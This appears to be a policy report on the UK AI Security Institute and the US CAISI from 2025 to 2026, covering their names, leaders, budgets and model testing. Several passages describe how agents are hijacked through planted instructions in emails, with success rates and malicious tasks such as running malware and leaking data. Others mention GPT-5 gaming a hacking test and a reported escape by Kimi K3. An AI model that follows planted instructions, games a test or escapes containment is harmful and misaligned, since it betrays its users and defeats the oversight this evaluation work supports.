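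The timing of the new name encouraged suspicion. Three days before Kyle's speech, US Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

### Did the work change?

The institute grew after the change. The table compares the two periods. Its figure for the later British budget is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the US center's $10 million a year by eight, the ratio ABC News reported.

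| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | Safety and security, including bias and misinformation | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and autonomous systems, but not bias or free speech |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete |
| Staff | Dozens in about 2024 | Hundreds by 2026 |
| Money | £100 million to start the original taskforce | About $80 million a year |
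| Power to compel testing | None | None |

The staff figures come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which describes two years of growth that the foundation's new head partly oversaw. The budget figures are harder to compare because the £100 million was a starting sum, not an annual budget, but they show no sign of a cut. An HM Treasury package, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), also included new money for the institute. Growth alone does not show that safety research survived. The institute could have kept every old project while giving most of the new posts to crime and cybersecurity, and it has not published how many people work on each subject.

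Work on bias was the clearest loss, but it had never been a large part of the institute's testing. The institute's early findings, in February 2024, mentioned racial bias in image generators. Its next major round of published tests, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards. By then the institute resembled the security body that Kyle described in February 2025.

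The institute also kept studying risks that can arise without a criminal or a hostile state. In a statement to Parliament on the new name, a minister warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's May 2025 research agenda included alignment and control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do). In October, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*).

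The institute's spending on outside research also suggests that alignment survived the change. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic safety", or how society could withstand the effects of AI. In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, it opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose partners included the Canadian AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. AISI now lists more than £15 million in grants under its work on solutions. The fund is strong evidence that alignment remained part of the institute's work because it was new, and the institute could have spent the money on something closer to its new name.

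The institute also kept its main piece of software, Inspect, which it had released in May 2024. Inspect is a free framework for testing AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, specifies how the model should attempt them and which tools it may use, and chooses how to score the answers. Other people can then run the same test on another model or check the first result. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Inspect would therefore keep much of its value even if the British institute closed, provided that someone else maintained the code.

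Two reports from December 2026 illustrate the institute's current work. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether a model could find its own way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately planted a weakness. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, all of which made the test easier. Even so, the result led the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience.

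The other report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It calls alignment unsolved and mentions an incident during the institute's own testing in which a system did not behave as intended. The institute would have had little reason to do this research if it had abandoned AI safety.

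### Retreat or protection?

Many observers saw the new name as a retreat. Meyer (2025) linked the two announcements in the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, and eWeek called the narrower scope a significant departure from the original mandate. In autumn 2025, Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described this as a step toward security and defence and "away from safety".

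The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of AI companies, had a different concern. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and intelligence uses of frontier AI. It argued that these systems themselves threaten national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. On this view, even excellent testing by the UK institute could make matters worse if its approval helped governments use unreliable systems in dangerous settings. Continued spending on alignment does not answer that objection. Answering it would require knowing whether defence officials ever rejected or changed a system because of the UK institute's results.

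Hogarth denied that the institute's purpose had changed, saying in a statement in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* that its focus "from the start has been on security". The tests of May 2024 largely support him, although the plans in the founding documents covered more than security. The government also had political reasons to change the name. It wanted good relations with an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, and American companies owned nearly all the models the institute most needed to test. Calling the work "security" may have let it continue with less opposition.

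No one can say whether the institute would have lost money or access under its old name. But the argument that the new name protected the institute looks stronger than it did in early 2025, because the safety work continued. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about loss of control in terms that would have suited the original institute. They said that AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to oversee them and that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

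The change was a loss for people concerned about bias, and the success of the alignment work does not make up for it. The government holds that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, under laws such as those on equality and data protection. Those regulators can act on a biased hiring tool, but they do not routinely get to examine frontier models before release.

### New leaders and a missing host

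The institute's leaders changed several times after February 2025, but some of its early staff moved into more senior government roles. Ilott, its founding director, became interim director general for AI at its host department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in August 2025. His new role included responsibility for the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. The same month, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's adviser on AI and split her time between the two jobs, as Markson (2025) reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Leung had led governance work at OpenAI and had earlier helped build the governance programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

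Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. By late August the government had scrapped DSIT, and Beaumont, the intelligence official whose appointment had worried observers, was returning to GCHQ after less than a year as director. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped establish the institute, replaced him, and Nate Burnikell joined from DSIT as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

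Ilott went on to lead a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

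It is unclear which department now hosts the institute. In December 2026 its website still placed it within DSIT, which the government had abolished months earlier. For now, this seems to matter less than the prime minister's attention. On 30 November Burnham quoted the directors' letter to a parliamentary committee, called for a G20 agreement on AI and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The institute has kept his support despite losing its department, whereas Oxford's institute had lost the support of its faculty well before it closed.

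That support may be temporary, and it has not settled the institute's purpose. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had already said in August that the government would consider making testing compulsory if necessary, according to IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

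### Testing with the American institute

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together and to exchange staff and information. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released, and published the Claude evaluation that November and the o1 evaluation in December. They tested biological and cyber capabilities and the models' ability to write software and help with AI research. For Claude, they also tested whether users could evade its safeguards.

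Joint testing helps because one institute can catch another's mistakes. If two teams use different methods and find the same ability, the result is less likely to come from a badly designed task. The companies also have a reason to prefer joint testing, since they can answer many questions once instead of repeating the answers for each institute.

The partnership continued after both bodies changed their names. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the two governments' testers had looked for flaws in its products and safeguards, and how it had fixed some of them. In October 2026 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still named the American center as a partner in three years of testing and research. The British institute wrote that dangers were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. It wanted to agree on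 better practices with developers and perhaps turn them into formal standards later, but was not trying to impose requirements.

By then the White House had shown that it could easily interrupt the institute's work. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

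The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called the reversal a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But Anthropic had begun holding models back before the first report, so the real gap was probably longer. The institute has since regained at least some access. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, describes tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November.

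This episode complicates the argument that the word "security" protected the institute. If models are a matter of national security, even a close ally's testers are a possible risk. The new name may have made the institute's work more acceptable in Washington, but it gave the institute no right of access to American models. Even a British law requiring access might have been hard to enforce against companies under pressure from their own government.

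Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access to models. They want it to help British companies learn to test AI systems, make Inspect a common standard, and research topics such as how to verify and trace what AI agents do. They also warn against spreading the technical staff too thin. They credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so moving staff away from this work would be a real loss. Their proposals are a sensible way to prepare for another interruption in access, but nobody outside a company can find a dangerous flaw before release without seeing the model.

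### The international network

The institute also works with counterparts in other countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety bodies, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute chaired it first.

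The network's most concrete output has been a series of joint tests. The members wanted to know whether institutes in different countries would get comparable results from the same test, and why any results differed. The first exercise used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. Later exercises tested models in about ten languages, and then AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the agent tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity.

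Running a test in many countries exposes problems that one laboratory could miss. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and a translated question may be easier or harder than the original. An agent's score also depends on choices such as how many attempts it gets. The members therefore learned more from the exercises about how to test than about which models were dangerous. The exercises were less useful for stopping a harmful release than the British and American tests of late 2024, which covered new models before their public release.

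In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name dropped "safety" and "institutes". It was a fair description of what the members had been doing, and it suited governments that no longer wanted "safety" in a name, including the US government. The network has no power over AI companies and cannot force its members to share information.

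The UK has reasons to want the coordinating role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many set up with British help, and argue that the institute can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. A shared method also lets smaller countries check models without building every test themselves. But most of these countries have even less influence over American developers than Britain does. When the White House asked companies to hold back their models in September 2026, the network could not offer the UK a substitute for those models.

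## What the US AI Safety Institute passed on to its successor

The US AI Safety Institute, which had run joint tests with Britain in late 2024, lost its political backer when Joe Biden left the presidency in January 2025. Less than five months later, the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a new mandate that put national security and competition with China ahead of the general study of AI risk. The renamed institute kept its testing work, its agreements with AI companies and its small budget.

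### The institute in January 2025

The institute was housed in NIST, a standards agency with about 3,400 employees. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NIST a large role in developing ways to test AI systems, and the Commerce Department set up the institute soon afterward. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute's purpose was to advance "the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced AI by developing tests and guidelines. Congress had not established the institute by law, so a new administration could change or close it on its own authority.

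Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser in Biden's White House, directed the institute. Paul Christiano, an alumnus of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and founder of the Alignment Research Center, led its work on AI safety. It is unclear how many people worked for them. Axios (2025) reported that most of the staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. The government can dismiss probationary employees much more easily than established ones.

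The budget was probably about $10 million a year in 2024 and 2025. That figure comes from *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on the blog of Granted AI, a vendor. Better sources exist only for 2026.

### The cuts that mostly missed the institute

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal did not abolish the institute (Fortune, 2025). Kelly left in early February and later joined Anthropic. The institute's staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris.

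On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of its semiconductor programme's staff, and that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar total but added that officials had not made a final decision. Fortune wrote the next day that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for".

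The actual cut was much smaller and did not gut the institute. On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number that Axios had forecast. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the semiconductor offices, and none of the 73 were technical staff. So the institute lost at most 31 people in this cut, none of them researchers or engineers. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* later reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts.

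Other parts of NIST lost far more people. CyberScoop reported that NIST's information technology office lost about 89 employees in a year, leaving 289. Those losses matter to the institute's successor because it relies on colleagues at NIST for work on technical standards, but the people who left were not its own staff. People may also have resigned from the institute during these months, but it is unclear how many.

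### The old and new mandates

Before the announcement in June 2025, officials were considering the name "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", which would have kept the word "safety". A draft press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before.

The final version, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was harsher. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

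The table compares the duties Lutnick listed for the renamed center, CAISI, with the institute's stated purpose, its agreements, and Kelly's plans from March 2024. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* describes those plans.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | New models before and after release, by voluntary agreement | AI capabilities, by voluntary agreement | Kept |
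| Work with other agencies | Joint tests of national security risks | Joint tests and shared methods | Kept |
| Risks | Risks of advanced AI in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidelines | Safe development and use of AI | Security of AI systems, and voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks to tell it from authentic material | Not mentioned | Dropped |
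| Foreign AI | Not a stated task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International work | Common approaches with allies | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of standards | Redirected |

Lutnick made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, a role that Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already given the institute for voluntary testing.

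The written mandate's greatest loss was the general duty to study the risks of advanced AI. The word "demonstrable" in the new mandate favours dangers that people can already test for, such as a model's help with a cyberattack, over dangers that may appear only in future systems, such as loss of human control. The 2024 joint tests with Britain measured how well models could help with AI research, partly because such models might speed up progress beyond what people can oversee. The new mandate does not require tests like these, but it allows them, since the three risks it names are only examples.

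In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that gave the center 17 tasks, ranging from measurement research to analysis of global competition. Slides from NIST (2026) list the center's five areas of focus in March 2026 as spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries; loss of control is not among them.

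Even so, the staff continued some work on AI systems that misbehave without an attacker's help. In January 2026 the center asked the public how to secure AI agents, including those that pursue "misaligned objectives" (Federal Register, 2026), and received about 400 responses. CAISI also searched records of its own tests for cheating. In one case GPT-5 was supposed to solve a hacking puzzle but found a published solution online and submitted the answer. Such cheating makes it harder to measure hacking skill, and it is also a small example of an AI system pursuing a score by means its testers did not intend.

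The mandate did turn away from long-term risk, as Carvao concluded from the new name. But the center expanded the testing, so Brad Carson, whom MacKenzie quoted as seeing the old mission continue, was mostly right about that part of the work.

### Who stayed, and in which teams

Kelly's is the only senior departure of early 2025 that is easy to date, and it is unclear how long Christiano stayed. There was probably a good deal of continuity among the technical staff, since the firings spared them and the center's researchers still wrote about the institute's last experiments as their own a year later. But they published as unnamed "technical staff", so outsiders can't calculate what share of people remained.

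The center's structure is clearer. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a page that NIST first posted in February 2026, lists six teams:

- Agent Security tries to trick or hijack AI agents and writes guidance on protecting them.
- Cyber tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws.
- Chem/Bio tests chemical and biological capabilities.
- Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign models and works with developers on tests before release.
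- Applied Systems studies AI in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.
- Partnerships manages agreements, guidelines and work on standards.

None of them focuses mainly on alignment. The closest is Agent Security, which also studies reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

In December 2025 the center was recruiting engineers, biologists and security experts, and advertised itself as "a startup within government" with offices in Washington and San Francisco (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*). By the end of September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months in the post (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

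### From two testing agreements to five

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. They also agreed to joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. Either company could therefore have withdrawn when the government changed, but neither did.

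According to NIST's slides from March 2026, such a memorandum gives the center access to models before and after release. The center shares its results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards, and the developer waives the terms of service that would otherwise forbid testers from trying to break those safeguards. It is unclear which of these provisions date from 2024.

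On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can find out what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's original statement mentioned only unclassified ones.

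The purpose of the agreements changed along with the terms. In 2024 NIST wrote about improving safety and reducing risks. In 2026 it still wanted developers to improve their products voluntarily, but it also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". A company that hopes for government support against Chinese rivals may welcome that aim, which could help explain why three more companies signed.

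Access to models grew more than anything else the institute passed on. The center's later work confirms that developers were cooperating in practice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) measured the capabilities of recent Anthropic and OpenAI models with some safeguards switched off, an option the public versions do not offer.

### Tests, partners and money

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say how many of these the old institute carried out. The center has published only a few of its results, so outsiders can use the total to judge how active it is, but they can tell little about how good its tests are.

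The institute created the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 to bring in experts from other parts of the government. The center still chairs it. In March 2026 the other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They help run tests that need specialist knowledge, for example of pathogens, and use the results in their own work. The taskforce probably also gave the institute some political protection, because through it the institute had become useful to security agencies before the administration changed.

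The institute's consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits also survived. It had more than 200 members when it opened in February 2024 and more than 290 in March 2026, though its name no longer included "Safety" by then. NIST was planning to "re-envision" the consortium, so its size is weak evidence of how active its members were. Separate agreements gave the center access to private benchmarks and data from organizations such as METR, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

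The center's funding grew much less than its workload. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 spending agreement set aside at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, including "up to $10,000,000" for the center. That wording guarantees no minimum. The center also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the center's 2026 resources at about $15 million. The think tank estimated that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year for its new tasks.

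Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). In budget slides from that June, NIST (2026) proposed to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while asking for about 14% less for its laboratory programmes as a whole. The extra money was for speeding up innovation and increasing America's lead over foreign competitors, which was not the institute's purpose. If Congress approves the increase, the center will have a much larger budget than the institute ever had.

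### How the center tested DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the staff compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The evaluation combined a method from the old institute with questions from the new mandate.

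The inherited method tests for agent hijacking. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to summarize the day's email, and one message might contain hidden instructions to forward every file to a stranger. The agent may follow those instructions because agents cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, plants an attack in the data, and records how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

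The institute published experiments of this kind on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. They used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. British and American testers then wrote new attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had set aside. In another experiment, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. A model can therefore look safer than it is when testers use only existing attacks or try each task only once.

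The institute's staff also added new malicious tasks to AgentDojo, in which an attacker tries to make the agent download and run an untrusted program, send out a user's private data, or write personalized phishing emails. The DeepSeek evaluation used very similar tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions, and hijacked agents ran malware, sent phishing emails and gave away login details. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents both studies as parts of one programme.

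NIST has since changed the credit for the January experiments to the center, which did not exist at the time. The department's data catalogue still credits the code, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, to the US AI Safety Institute.

The new mandate changed what the staff measured besides security. They counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that suited the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many from DeepSeek's models as from the American ones. They also measured adoption, reporting that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Testing for political bias is reasonable, since a business might unknowingly build a product on a biased model, but a test based on one government's talking points cannot detect bias in favour of any other government.

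In a later study of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English.

Lutnick said the DeepSeek report showed "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The center was more careful, calling the results preliminary and warning that including a model was not an endorsement, as MeriTalk reported. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

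One headline finding was also broader than its evidence. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on comparing DeepSeek's best model with just one American model, GPT-5 mini, which was 35% cheaper on average.

The center's later evaluations are the best evidence that its staff did more than produce material for Lutnick. In the spring of 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By then CAISI was using its own private hijacking test. It was also using software to search for attacks suited to each model, which people had done by hand in January 2025.

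The center also developed a more careful way to compare overall ability, borrowed from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center converts these abilities to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. If GPT-5.5 solved a certain task nine times in ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about four times in ten.

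On this measure the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with only about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. The center's estimate deserves more trust because it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on.

The center's security comparisons need more caution. In the GLM-5.2 assessment's security tests, the American models had their companies' extra filters switched on, while the center ran the Chinese models on its own servers. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing finished products with bare models. Outsiders can make such corrections only because the center publishes its methods. In June 2026, Republican senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026).

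## The US center under political pressure in 2026

The American center lost two directors in 2026 and, by several accounts, much of its freedom to publish. The White House became more involved in running it, while its staff kept testing models.

### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, who had co-written OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper and later worked at Anthropic, became director of the center on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, whose anonymous sources said the White House had forced him out because of his work at Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

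The Commerce Department gave a different account of the same week. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the post and who made the decision. Both could be partly true, since a new employee could still be filling in forms in the first week, and the department could have picked Fall after the White House objected. But the Post's sources explained why the department changed its mind so suddenly, and the department did not. The department also did not raise the ordinary objection that Burns would have been responsible for testing his former employer's models.

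Under Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, the center announced testing agreements with three more companies on 5 May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering closer oversight of AI, including clearance of new models before release.

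Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But in July, two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as before. Paul Christiano, who had joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety.

### The June order to stop publishing

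On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days. The order gave the main new tasks to agencies other than the center. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director could decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

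A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. Officials had become more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They expected the center to continue its tests internally and to keep working with other agencies. But some officials thought Trump's order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

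There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. But the center can publish a score without describing the attack. Budd, who supported the NSA's role, argued in his letter of 26 June that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

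The center also had little say over what happened to the models it tested. That summer the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall's office seems to have tested Mythos only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer nonetheless describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people who had influence with the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

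Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Bessent and Cairncross had clashed. David Sacks, one of the president's main AI advisers, had left his post earlier in the year, and another was about to leave. The center was still housed in the Commerce Department but had no obvious political backer.

Transformer contrasts this with the British institute. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This may suggest that the American center found fewer, but it shares its results with developers in confidence, so it may have found flaws without being credited publicly.

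### An acting head and an unpublished framework

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning. A department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although the department had introduced him in April as the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, an engineer who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in early November.

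On 3 August the White House said it had finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not release the document, the measures it would use, or the date companies would start following it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assessed frontier models and limited access to them (MLex, 2026, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity*).

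Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked him to explain the loss of both directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports by 1 September. The letter cites press reports that the White House forced out both Burns and Fall, but the department says Fall resigned.

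Khanna also complained that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the center to study both and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Khanna thought the lack of a director was especially dangerous because Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

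A lawsuit produced no more information about the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but around the end of October Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is therefore unclear what happens when a model does badly in the tests, or how many of the tests the center runs. Transformer reported in July that the center would have a "crucial" role, and Reuters reported in October that it had some role, but outsiders cannot check how large that role is.

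### A third name and a second line of command

NIST quickly complied with Trump's 29 September order to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its main AI page, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last updated on 30 September. The center took the name CAISSI around the same time, and no later than 12 October.

Despite the center's new name, the duties listed on its NIST page are essentially those that Lutnick gave it in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

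The changes around the center mattered more. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that in early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar".

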